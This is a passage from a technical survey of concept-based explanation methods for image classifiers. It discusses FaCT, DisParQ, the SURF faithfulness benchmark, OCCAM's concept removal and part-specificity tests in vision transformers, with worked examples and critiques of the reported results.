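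The blurring result suggests that the classifier needs something in the region, but it doesn't show that the landing-gear feature is important. Blurring nine patches changes about 18% of the image and affects every feature active there, whereas zeroing the landing-gear feature lowered the logit by only 0.073.

Sharma suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features, so that removing one understates the importance of the broader concept. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports a result consistent with this: zeroing the most active features together sharply reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer that classifies images by matching them to text. However, this may remove too much, because the largest features make up much of the representation, and the drop in accuracy does not show which of them mattered. Removing groups of related features would be a better test, which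 Sharma proposes as future work. Sharma also acknowledges that eight features from one network may not be typical.

In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), steering usually, but not always, moved the chosen feature in the intended direction. The paper's method also breaks down a feature of the whole image into features of individual patches, which correspond to different regions and cause different visual changes when steered.

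### FaCT: a network that has to use its concepts

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the concepts part of the classifier, so every prediction depends on them. It inserts a TopK SAE into the network and passes only the reconstructed activations to the next layer. Whatever the SAE fails to capture is discarded, so there is no residual like the one that made MCD's explanations hard to interpret.

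To trace the concepts' contributions through the later layers, they use B-cos networks, which have no biases. In place of an ordinary weighted sum, each unit of a B-cos network computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1),

where w has length 1 and B is a fixed number. Once we know the input, the second factor is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Chaining the layers together gives another weighted sum. The logit is therefore exactly equal to the sum of the concepts' contributions, even if the concepts come from an early layer. The same calculation traces each concept back to the pixels.

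Suppose B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first input contributes all of this and the second contributes nothing. Yet setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Exact contributions therefore add up to the output for this input, but they don't show how the output would change if a concept were removed.

A deletion test is therefore worthwhile even though the sum is exact. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, the logit and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked them by gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers.

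The test also revealed a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. At one layer, deleting a few of them made accuracy collapse. They may serve as substitutes for the missing biases, in which case the network would need them even though they wouldn't help explain any particular class. When the researchers protected this set from deletion, the traced contributions still ranked concepts better than the other measures did.

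FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below that of the original B-cos networks. To measure whether a concept highlights the same thing in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the highlighted regions using DINOv2's activations and subtracted the score of a random concept. The average score was 0.37 for FaCT and 0.09 for the individual activations of a B-cos network. The score measures consistency according to another network, so it is not evidence for or against faithfulness.

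Thirty-eight volunteers also rated how interpretable the concepts were. FaCT's concepts scored far higher than individual activations at both early and late layers. For early-layer concepts that had scored 2.5 or less out of five without heatmaps, adding heatmaps raised the ratings by about half a point. This probably overstates the benefit, because concepts chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the second time anyway.

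The advantage of shared concepts is clearest in a basketball photograph that the network misclassified as volleyball. Concepts for a ball, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while two others each contributed to only one. ACE could show an analyst that jerseys score highly for basketball, but not that the same concept also supports volleyball.

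### DisParQ: one part for every patch

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, published in October 2026, start from DINOv2 and leave it unchanged. Their method turns its activations into a short list of parts:

1. Compare the activations at each position with a dictionary of 1,024 concepts.
2. Choose the 16 concepts that fit the image best.
3. Assign every position to exactly one of the 16.
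4. Record how each region differs from its concept, using a code from a learned list. This is the region's attribute, and it might distinguish one type of wheel from another.
5. Train a decoder to predict DINOv2's summary of the whole image from the concepts, their positions and their attributes alone.

A linear classifier then predicts the class from the decoder's output. Steps 1 to 4 need no labels or text.

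Assigning each position to one concept imposes the same constraint as K-means, but the attributes make up for much of what is lost. With them, accuracy on ImageNet was 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for a linear classifier on DINOv2's own summary. The gap was also small for kinds of bird (89.4% against 90.4%) and somewhat larger for models of car (91.0% against 93.2%). Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A list of part names is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the classifier also relies on what the parts look like.

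Pardyl and colleagues measured how consistently a concept covers the same part in different images, using PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines of parts. DisParQ scored highest, though its score was still low at 16.3%. A method called CFM, which names its concepts using text, scored 12.4%, and three SAEs scored between 4.4% and 9.8%. Two of the SAEs normally use more than 16 concepts per image and were limited to 16 for this test, which may have lowered their scores.

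In one study, 120 people saw examples of a concept and then chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net (an older method based on typical patches) and 53% for CFM. Guessing would give 25%.

To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove one concept from the description, run the decoder again and measure how far the class logit falls. The four largest falls made up 56% to 100% of the total fall, summed over all concepts whose removal lowered the logit. This total leaves out concepts that counted against the class, and it can miss parts that carry the same information as each other.

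This avoids filling a hole in the photograph, but it is not the same as removing the part from the scene. DINOv2 is a transformer, so it combines information from across the image before DisParQ divides it into parts. The entries for the door and the road may still carry traces of the wheel after the "wheel" entry is removed. The wheel's attribute may also contain information about the rest of the car. The drop in the logit measures how much the decoder and classifier depend on that entry, which may differ from how much they depend on the wheel. Pardyl and colleagues warn that their concepts do not establish that a prediction is "causally grounded", and that even coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations.

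## SURF: checking the faithfulness measures with random explanations

FaCT, DisParQ and the Archetypal SAE each came with their own tests, as ACE, CRAFT and MCD had before them. Readers can't compare scores across these tests, and the tests themselves may be faulty. In a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, Kumar and Ahuja checked two existing measures by applying them to explanations of known quality, including random ones. They then compared seven methods using their own measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness).

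### A different test for each method

This table summarises their survey of the measures that came with each method. CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and measures their importance with gradients.

| Method | What the test does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | paints a concept's pixels grey | accuracy |
| MCD | fills a concept's pixels from their surroundings | accuracy |
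| HU-MCD | masks a concept's pixels inside the network | accuracy |
| CDISCO, test A | paints a concept's pixels grey | number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, test B | sets the network weights linked to a concept to zero | accuracy |
| CRAFT | sets a concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activations | class logit |
| ICE | rebuilds the activations from the concepts | error in the correct class's logit; agreement on the top class |
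| ConceptSHAP | trains a small network to rebuild the activations | accuracy compared with the original network's |

ICE and ConceptSHAP use surrogate tests, and the others use deletion tests. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly and deletion produces off-distribution inputs, so they didn't try random explanations on these tests. Doing so would have been useful. If a random ranking of CRAFT's concepts lowered the logit as fast as the Sobol ranking, that would be a more direct objection to CRAFT's test than their general argument.

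SAE developers usually measure how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations. Kumar and Ahuja object that this number doesn't show how much the predictions will change. They make a similar complaint about the KL divergence, which FACE also uses. It is good for comparing two methods, but a single value, such as 0.22, means little by itself.

Papers continue to introduce new measures. *Why Fake?* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, copies the concept amounts from one image into the representation of another, then checks whether the detector's prediction matches its prediction for the first image. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) disturbs the image and calculates the correlation between the strength of the disturbance and the change in the model's response to a concept. Both papers date from July 2026, which may have been too soon to take SURF into account.

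### Three requirements and a simple sum

Kumar and Ahuja want a surrogate to meet three requirements:

- It should be simple, so that a reader could do the same calculation.
- It should use everything in the explanation, including the stated importance of each concept. Otherwise, wrong importances can't affect the result.
- The comparison should cover the scores of all classes, and not only the correct or predicted one.

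By their assessment, the surrogates for ICE and ConceptSHAP fail all three. Both surrogates rebuild the full list of activations before computing the prediction, neither uses the importances, and both measures evaluate only one class per image.

SURF's surrogate multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results. If u_ik is the amount of class i's concept k in an image, and α_ik is the importance of that concept for class i, the estimated score is

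ŷ_i = α_i1 u_i1 + α_i2 u_i2 + … + α_iK u_iK.

The network's final layer has the same form, since each logit is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. The surrogate needs no training.

SURF then reports two errors. The logit error is the average of |y_i − ŷ_i| over all images and classes, where y_i is the network's logit. For the probability error, the usual rescaling turns both sets of scores into probabilities, p and p̂, and the error for an image is

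½ (|p_1 − p̂_1| + |p_2 − p̂_2| + … + |p_C − p̂_C|),

where C is the number of classes. This is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one list into the other, so it is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed 1.

Suppose two classes use the same two concepts, and a photograph contains 2 units of "logo" and 1 unit of "wheel".

| Class | Importance of logo | Importance of wheel | Surrogate's score | Network's logit |
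|---|---|---|---|---|
| police van | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 3 |
| school bus | 0 | 1 | 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

The logit error is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The network's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, while the surrogate's are 0.73 and 0.27. The probability error is therefore (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15, although both models classify the image as a police van.

One error can be low while the other is high. With 101 classes, a surrogate could get 100 logits exactly right and be off by 5 on the predicted class. The logit error would be only 0.05, but the prediction might well change. Conversely, scores of 5 and 3 in the example would give a logit error of 2 but a probability error of 0, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The logit error can therefore be high for a mistake that doesn't affect the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja require both errors to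 be low.

### One perfect explanation and two random ones

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so a faithfulness measure can't be checked against known answers. Kumar and Ahuja therefore built explanations whose order of quality is known in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object.

The perfect explanation comes from the network's final layer, where each class has a list of weights, f. The explanation gives each class one concept, v, which points in the same direction as f but has length 1. The concept's importance is the length of f. Multiplying v by this importance gives back f, so the explanation loses no information about the weights.

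They then damaged this explanation in two steps. They first replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1 while keeping the concepts, then replaced the concepts with random directions as well. A sound measure should give worse scores at each step. The table shows how often each surrogate picked the network's top class, averaged over ten runs, along with SURF's probability error.

| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF | SURF's probability error |
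|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| random importances and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure gives full marks to random importances because they never enter the calculation. It rebuilds the activations, h, from the concept and applies the final layer's weights to the result. For the perfect concept, this gives

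f · ((h · v) v) = (h · v)(f · v) = (h · v)|f| = h · f,

which is the original logit (leaving out the constant). The importances could be anything. ICE's measure does notice random concepts, because a random direction among 2,048 activations lies almost at right angles to the class's weights, and the rebuilt logit is then close to zero.

ConceptSHAP's measure gets the order backwards. Random concepts still carry information that the measure's small learned network can use. Photographs of the same class have similar activations, so their scores along a random direction are similar too, and the network can probably learn which scores go with which class. The correct predictions then come from the network's training when they should come from the concepts. The network's output scores were otherwise absurd, with an average logit error of 168, but a measure that checks only the top class would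 not reveal this.

The 9.0% for the perfect explanation is harder to understand, because the small network could in principle have reproduced every logit. It only had to multiply the concept's score by a fixed list of activations, chosen so that each class's weights turn the result back into the right logit. With 2,048 activations and 101 classes, such a list should exist. The training must have failed to find it, perhaps partly because Kumar and Ahuja started with a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for the training algorithm they used (Adam).

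They also trained a version to minimise the logit error directly, and it agreed with the network on about 6% of images in all three cases. The reversal therefore appears in only one of the two versions, although that version uses the same kind of training objective as the original. Yeh and colleagues' network also receives the scores of all the concepts together, while this one uses the concepts of one class at a time. Better training might therefore improve the score for the perfect explanation, but it would not help with the random one, where the measure fails because the learned network is too capable.

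SURF was guaranteed to give the perfect explanation zero error, because that explanation consists of the final layer's weights and SURF's surrogate is the formula for that layer. The check suits SURF because both the ideal explanation and the surrogate are linear. However, the final layer is also linear, so a linear surrogate seems appropriate for it.

The step with random importances is less informative than it looks because each class has only one concept, so there is no ranking of concepts to disturb. Random importances only rescale each class's score. They seem mostly to have shrunk it, since the score of the correct class was off by 83% on average while the top class stayed the same in 97.5% of images. SURF's large probability error at this step therefore comes mainly from scores of the wrong size. A useful further check would use several concepts per class and shuffle the importances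 among them, which would keep their sizes similar.

### Seven methods on one network

For the main comparison, Kumar and Ahuja used the same ResNet-50, which classified 95.6% of its test images correctly. Every method found five concepts per class in the training images, and SURF measured the errors on test images. The last row repeats the sanity check's random explanation, which had only one concept per class.

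| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful to the network. Even the SAE puts almost 20% of the probability on the wrong classes. The methods look worse still when compared with the random explanation, which Kumar and Ahuja do not do. On logit error, ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all did slightly worse than random directions. The random explanation's scores were close to zero, so an error of 3.17 is roughly what giving every class a score of zero would produce.

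They offer two reasons for the poor results. One is that most of these methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class. To estimate the "helicopter" score of a photograph of a piano, the surrogate has to describe the piano using five helicopter concepts, which fit it badly. NMF makes this worse because the amounts depend non-linearly on the activations.

The other reason is that most of the methods don't require the concepts' contributions to add up to the logit. In ICE, MCD and HU-MCD they do add up, but only when a residual is included. Kumar and Ahuja left the residual out of MCD and HU-MCD, which made the test stricter. MCD needed this stricter test because its sums are exact when the residual is included.

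### The units of importance

CRAFT's surrogate had the same top class as the network for 90.6% of the images, yet its probability error was about as bad as that of a random explanation. A likely cause is that CRAFT's importances are in the wrong units. They are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance between 0 and 1, and there is no basis in CRAFT for expecting the amount of a concept multiplied by its Sobol index to give a logit.

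If the resulting scores are too small, the classes can keep the same ranking while their probabilities become nearly equal. In the police van example, dividing all the importances by ten would still rank the van first, but its probability would fall to 0.52 and the probability error would rise from 0.15 to 0.36.

MCD had an advantage in this respect. Kumar and Ahuja set the importance of each MCD direction to its product with the class's weights, explaining that this lets the surrogate reproduce the output. This choice is consistent with MCD's own definition of relevance and gives importance in the same units as the logits. The same product can be computed for CRAFT's concepts, and using it instead of the Sobol index would show whether CRAFT's poor score comes from its concepts or only from how it measures their importance.

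There is a case for leaving CRAFT as it is, because its users see the Sobol index, and a user who can't get from the explanation to the prediction has a real problem. But the benchmark doesn't establish the stronger conclusion that CRAFT's concepts misdescribe the network.

Kumar and Ahuja also compared the order in which the surrogate and the network ranked the 101 classes, which would not change if all the scores shrank by the same factor. The correlation was 0.37 for the SAE and 0.15 or less for every other method, so units don't account for all of the disagreement. The network gives many of these classes hardly any probability, so a low correlation may not matter to someone asking about the top few.

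Other adaptations may also have affected the ranking:

- ConceptSHAP normally finds one set of concepts for all classes. Kumar and Ahuja had it find 100 and then kept the five with the largest Shapley values for each class. SURF also drops the small network that ConceptSHAP trains together with its concepts.
- Part of CDISCO's code was missing from its public release, so they wrote it themselves.
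- The SAE learned 505 concepts, five for each of the 101 classes, and could use five of them at a time.
- Each MCD concept can have dozens of dimensions, so five of them may contain far more numbers than five concepts from CRAFT.

The last of these probably affects the comparison most, as it did when MCD's developers compared it with ICE.

### Faces, ages and two more networks

Kumar and Ahuja repeated the comparison on two different tasks: a MobileNetV2 identifying which attributes are present in a celebrity photograph, and a vision transformer estimating a person's age from a photograph of their face. Many of the methods could not run on the transformer. For example, NMF can't handle its negative activations, and ConceptSHAP works only for classification.

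| Method | Attributes: logit error | Attributes: correct answers | Age: average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 2.83 | 96.6% | – |
| SAE | 3.16 | 81.9% | 3.67 |
| ICE | 5.55 | 76.1% | – |
| CDISCO | 6.77 | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| CRAFT | 6.87 | 19.6% | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 7.75 | 51.0% | – |

CRAFT's 19.6% is far below the 50% that random guessing would give. Its Sobol indices and concept amounts are never negative, so the surrogate can't produce a negative score on its own, and in a yes-or-no task a negative logit means "no". The surrogate therefore probably predicts "yes" every time, and is right only for the attributes that a person has.

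If so, about 80% of the answers should be "no", and a surrogate that always predicted "no" would be right that often. Kumar and Ahuja count ICE, MCD and the SAE as clearly better than chance. Against this tougher baseline, ICE would do worse, the SAE would do barely better, and only MCD would do convincingly better.

The SAE did well on ages. Its estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimates differed from people's real ages by 5.14 years. However, this SAE was hardly sparse, because there is only one output, so it had only five concepts and was allowed to use all five at once.

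Kumar and Ahuja also tried two older image classifiers on Caltech-101. The SAE had the lowest errors on both, with a probability error of 0.226 on Inception-V3 and 0.567 on VGG11. On VGG11, however, which method did better depended on the measure. The SAE had a logit error of 0.47, compared with 3.58 for ICE, but it picked the network's top class for only 62.4% of the images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. An analyst who wants to know why the network chose one class over the others has reason to care about how often the top class matches, since an explanation that leads to a different prediction does little to explain the network's choice.

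### An earlier version with different numbers

The results can also change a great deal with details of the set-up. An earlier version of Kumar and Ahuja's paper describes the same task, with a ResNet-50, Caltech-101 and five concepts per class, but reports these probability errors:

| Method | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| MCD | 0.079 | 0.426 |
| ICE | 0.438 | 0.628 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.587 | 0.882 |
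| CRAFT | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| CDISCO | 0.957 | 0.932 |

MCD was the exception to the earlier version's finding that existing methods are unfaithful, but the published version has no exception. The order of the methods stayed the same apart from the near-tie between CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, so the rankings seem more trustworthy than the individual values.

The network had probably changed between the earlier version and the published one. The fully random explanation's logit error rose from 1.70 to 3.17, which suggests that the logits had become almost twice as large. CRAFT's logit error rose from 1.70 to 3.19, so it closely matched the random explanation both times. This fits the suspicion that CRAFT's scores are too small to matter. A SURF score therefore needs a baseline from the same network before it can be judged good or bad.

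The earlier version included an experiment on manipulated images, which the published paper leaves out. Kumar and Ahuja made small changes to 100 photographs, chosen to shift the network's probabilities as far as possible, and measured whether the existing explanations still matched its output. The logit error rose for all five methods tested, by between 0.34 (MCD) and 0.73 (ICE). The probability error rose significantly only for CDISCO and CRAFT, and for ConceptSHAP it fell by 0.195. The attack targeted only the network, so one designed to mislead the explanations might increase the errors more.

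### More concepts, better explanations?

One would expect a longer explanation to be more faithful but harder to read. Kumar and Ahuja cite research showing that people can keep only a few items in mind at once. Yet earlier papers used 10 concepts for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT without measuring what the extra concepts added.

When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number on Caltech-101, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily. Both levelled off, which gives an analyst a natural place to stop. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. (ICE had improved steadily in the earlier version of the paper.)

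More information can make an explanation worse under SURF because the surrogate uses the importances the explanation method assigns, rather than fitting them to the network's output. If it fitted them, an extra concept could never increase the error on the images used for the fitting, because the fit could give it an importance of zero. If the importances are shares of a fixed total, as Shapley values are, adding concepts divides the same total among more of them and brings the sum no closer to the logit.

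MCD and HU-MCD have a trade-off between faithfulness and length, but these results give users of CRAFT or ConceptSHAP little reason to accept a longer list, since they may only need a different measure of importance.

### Must an explanation account for every class?

Much of the verdict depends on the requirement to reproduce the scores of all classes. CRAFT is designed to find the concepts that lead a network to predict "shovel", using images that the network classifies as shovels. SURF also tests whether those concepts predict the network's low shovel score for a photograph of a piano. With 101 classes, the predicted class contributes only 1 of the 101 terms in each image's logit error, so the error reveals very little about how well CRAFT explains the predicted class.

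Kumar and Ahuja justify the requirement with the definition of faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful if a surrogate can reproduce the network's output from it, and that output is the whole list of scores. They add that measures which check only one class can miss serious errors, as ConceptSHAP's measure did when it gave random concepts a score of 97.6%.

Another argument for them is that probabilities are relative. A network can give a photograph a high probability of being "basketball" because the basketball logit is high or because the volleyball logit is low, and concepts for basketball alone can't distinguish the two cases. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also consider it too restrictive to assume that each concept belongs to a single class.

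This is a good argument for shared concepts, but it doesn't mean a class-specific explanation is wrong about its own class. Reporting the error for the predicted class separately would show how much of the failure comes from that class. Kumar and Ahuja calculated this kind of error for the correct class in the sanity check, but did not include it in the benchmark.

The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the demand for simplicity. With five concepts, a reader can estimate one class's score using five multiplications and a sum, but estimating all 101 scores takes 505 multiplications, which is too many to do mentally.

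### What the final layer leaves out

SURF works only at the final layer, where the logits are weighted sums of the activations. Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover CRAFT's search for sub-parts in earlier layers. It also doesn't include ACE.

SURF also does not test whether people understand the concepts. The perfect explanation in the sanity check reproduces every logit exactly, but it has only one concept per class. For the police van class, that concept is effectively "looks like a police van", which does not identify any parts. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a test of how well people can interpret the concepts.

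## OCCAM and part removal: intervening on the image itself

A surrogate can match a network's output using concepts that the network does not use. So to find out whether a network responds to basketball jerseys, one has to change the jerseys in the image and run the network again.

### Association and effect

For a concept C, Goyal and colleagues' measure of such a change, the causal concept effect, is

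effect = E[f(x) | do(C present)] − E[f(x) | do(C absent)].

Here f(x) is the score for the class of interest and E is the average over images. "Do" means setting the concept deliberately and leaving everything else in the scene unchanged. Without it, the formula would only compare photographs that happen to contain jerseys with photographs that don't.

The two comparisons can give very different answers. Suppose 100 photographs contain jerseys and balls in these combinations:

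| | Ball | No ball |
|---|---|---|
| Jerseys | 45 | 5 |
| No jerseys | 5 | 45 |

Suppose also that a network's "basketball" score depends only on the ball, and is 0.9 with a ball and 0.1 without one. The average score is 0.82 for photographs with jerseys and 0.18 for those without, a difference of 0.64. But the average over all 100 photographs would be 0.5 whether we put every player in a jersey or removed all the jerseys, so jerseys have no causal effect on the score.

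A second network that relied only on jerseys would show a difference of 0.8 in both comparisons. Both networks give higher scores to photographs with jerseys, but only the second responds to the jerseys themselves.

Removing a concept measures its effect only on images that contain it. Suppose a third network gives a score of 0.9 when it sees both a ball and jerseys, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing jerseys from the 50 photographs that have them lowers the average score by 0.72, since 45 of the 50 also contain a ball. Adding jerseys to the other 50 raises the average by only 0.08, since just 5 of them contain a ball. The average effect over all 100 photographs is 0.4. All three figures are correct for the photographs they cover, but a removal test reports only the 0.72.

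### How OCCAM removes a concept

*OCCAM*, published in May 2026, automates removal for any classifier whose scores an analyst can see, even if its activations are hidden. It works in five steps:

1. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, lists the concepts it finds in a photograph.
2. SAM 3 outlines each concept. OCCAM discards any concept that SAM 3 can't outline.
3. LaMa, a program for repairing photographs, fills the outlined area to match its surroundings. It does this for one concept at a time, always starting from the original photograph.
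4. The classifier scores the edited photograph. The concept's contribution is the original score of the predicted class minus its new score.
5. OCCAM stores the concept, its outline, the edited photograph and the change in score in a graph that links concepts to images and images to classes. An analyst can then ask, for example, for the average drop caused by removing beaks from all photographs classified as macaws.

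The concepts don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody has to specify "wheel" in advance. But the language model lists what it identifies in the image, without any information about the classifier. For the astronaut that a network labelled "shovel", it would presumably propose "spacesuit" and not "ski pants". Removing the spacesuit could confirm that the network relied on that region, but not that it misidentified the region as ski pants.

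The graph, which *OCCAM* presents as a way to uncover dependencies between concepts, has a similar limitation. Every entry comes from removing a single concept, so averaging thousands of them won't reveal that two concepts are interchangeable.

The macaw example also shows that a large drop may not reveal which parts a classifier uses. A language model summarizing the graph noted that "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage" had very large average drops, while "beak" and "eye" had very small ones, and concluded that the classifier relied mainly on high-level category cues. However, the first four names probably all refer to the whole bird, and removing the bird should lower the score for "macaw" in any competent classifier, whichever parts it uses. The small drops for beaks and eyes are more informative, although the rest of the bird may be enough to make up for losing either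 one.

### Larger drops than a rival method

The main experiment compared OCCAM with CE-FAM on 15,380 images from Broden, a collection with hand-drawn outlines of objects, parts and materials. CE-FAM takes concepts from a fixed vocabulary and locates them using the network's activations. *OCCAM* applies the same removal procedure to both methods' regions and reports the fall in confidence as a percentage of the original score.

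| Network | Method | Average fall per concept | Largest fall per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CE-FAM | 44.2% | 84.1% |
| | OCCAM | 47.2% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CE-FAM | 49.1% | 87.8% |
| | OCCAM | 51.8% | 95.9% |
| Vision transformer | CE-FAM | 46.2% | 87.0% |
| | OCCAM | 49.7% | 96.2% |

OCCAM also found usable concepts in 99.6% of images, against 82.0% for CE-FAM. But a larger fall doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The comparison doesn't match regions by area and excludes only those that cover 99% or more of the image, so a method that proposes "bird" will beat one that proposes "beak". The largest fall also tends to grow with the number of concepts tried, since each is another chance of a large fall.

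The reported percentages are biased upwards because the formula counts any removal that raises the score as a fall of zero. If removing a region were equally likely to raise or lower the score by 10%, the average change would be zero, but the reported average fall would be 5%.

Another experiment, on five classifiers that match images to text, ranked concepts by an importance score adjusted for size and removed the top three, starting with the least important of the three. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 76% to 26% after the first removal and to 8% after the third. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 78% to 29% and then to 14%. *OCCAM* suggests that SigLIP spreads its evidence more widely. That may be true, but the experiment did not test removing random regions of the same size, so the editing itself could have caused some of the loss.

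*OCCAM* also compares its regions with the hand-drawn object outlines that ImageNet-S adds to ImageNet images. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 scored the same to two decimal places on all three measures, including a hit rate of 0.68. These scores therefore seem to depend much more on how well SAM 3 outlines objects than on what the classifier does. The outlines cover whole objects, so this comparison does not test parts either.

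### Does the rest of the image stay intact?

Removing a concept measures its effect only if the rest of the image stays the same. *OCCAM* checks this using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of a neural network's features across two sets of images. The distance between the original and edited photographs was 0.76 for Broden and 1.20 for ImageNet-S. *OCCAM* treats these small distances as evidence that confidence falls because the concepts are removed, not because the editing creates visual artefacts.

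I don't think a distance between collections can support this. An edit that changed nothing would score a perfect 0, so many tiny edits should also score low. The distance might hardly change if LaMa painted convincing feathers over a macaw's eye but left a strange smear in a few photographs. It also can't show whether an outline of the ball included the player's hand, or whether the ball's shadow stayed on the floor.

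It would be better to check each edit separately. One could remove background regions of the same size and shape, fill them in the same way, and subtract the resulting drop from the drop caused by removing the concept. People could also mark any object that was removed by mistake or any trace of the concept that remained. Filling from the surroundings probably reduces the problem of off-distribution inputs, but a bird whose head has been replaced by sky is still unlike most training photographs.

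### Changing an attribute instead of removing an object

In photographs of volleyball, *OCCAM* found that SigLIP was sensitive to smiling faces and "youth". Youth can't be removed from an image separately, so SAM 3 presumably outlined a young person, and LaMa removed that person along with their face, clothes and outstretched arms. The resulting fall in the score therefore can't show that age mattered. Testing that would require making the player look older without changing the pose or clothing.

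StylEx (2021) is an early example of this approach. It trains an image generator with the help of the classifier being examined, so that the generator can reproduce details the classifier responds to. It then searches the generator's internal settings for ones that change the classifier's output. With a classifier of cats and dogs, for example, a setting might open the animal's mouth or change the shape of its ears. The analyst sees the same animal before and after the change, with the classifier's score for each image.

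This suits properties such as age, colour and shape, which have no region to remove, and it avoids leaving a hole in the image. But the analyst still has to name each change by looking at it, and a setting that appears to control the ears may also alter the fur slightly. The generator is trained on photographs in which some properties usually occur together, so it may be unable to change one without the other. In the basketball example, a generator trained on few photographs of games without jerseys might remove the court along with the jerseys.

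### When the activations at one part describe another

Several of the methods described earlier locate a concept by where its activations are strong. If the activations at a bird's beak contribute most to the prediction, a reader will naturally conclude that the network used the beak. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested the assumption behind this conclusion, that activations at a part mainly describe that part. (Metonymy is a figure of speech in which something closely associated with a thing stands for it, such as "the crown" for a monarchy.)

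Aniraj and colleagues studied vision transformers, whose patches exchange information at every layer, so the activations for a patch covering the beak may also contain information about the wings. To measure this, they divided birds and faces into parts, averaged the activations within each part, and trained a linear classifier on each part's average to predict the attributes of every part. If the beak's activations describe only the beak, they should predict its colour well and the legs' colour badly.

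Part specificity is the difference between these two levels of success:

specificity = (average precision using the correct part) − (average precision using the other parts).

If activations at the head predict the head's attributes with a precision of 0.40, and activations at other parts predict them with a precision of 0.38, specificity is the difference, 0.02. A low value doesn't prove that information has moved between patches, because black heads and black wings often occur together. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test after blocking all exchange between parts, so that the head's activations could depend only on the head's patches. This removes the leakage but keeps the natural correlations.

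| Network | Birds, normal | Birds, parts isolated | Faces, normal | Faces, parts isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Isolating the parts raised specificity in all seven networks that allowed both versions of the test. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase as roughly threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but averaging the seven networks gives about twofold and sevenfold. Without isolation, the activations at a person's mouth predict whether the hair is blond almost as well as those at the hair. The larger increase for faces makes sense, because the colours of a bird's parts are related, whereas a smile is little evidence of whether someone is wearing a hat.

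DisParQ builds its parts on DINOv2. SAM's image encoder had a specificity of only 0.017 for birds and 0.094 for faces in the normal version. So a network can produce sharp outlines even when the activations inside an outline contain information from outside it.

The same problem could be dangerous in medicine, where a network might detect a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors have already inserted. On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the part that best predicted a condition overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on such X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time normally and 62% of the time with the parts isolated. This test is lenient, since any overlap counts. The largest improvement, from 40% to 90% for collapsed lungs, may be based on very few images, because every network's score for this condition is a multiple of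 10%.

Aniraj and colleagues also built a classifier that first finds the parts and then processes each one separately. Its precision on faces was 63.5%, compared with 72.0% for a model without this restriction. On birds, it was 34.2%, compared with 34.7%. Combining the restricted and unrestricted predictions gave the best results on both, 73.9% on faces and 36.3% on birds. But the combined prediction again depends partly on mixed activations, so the isolated parts no longer fully explain it.

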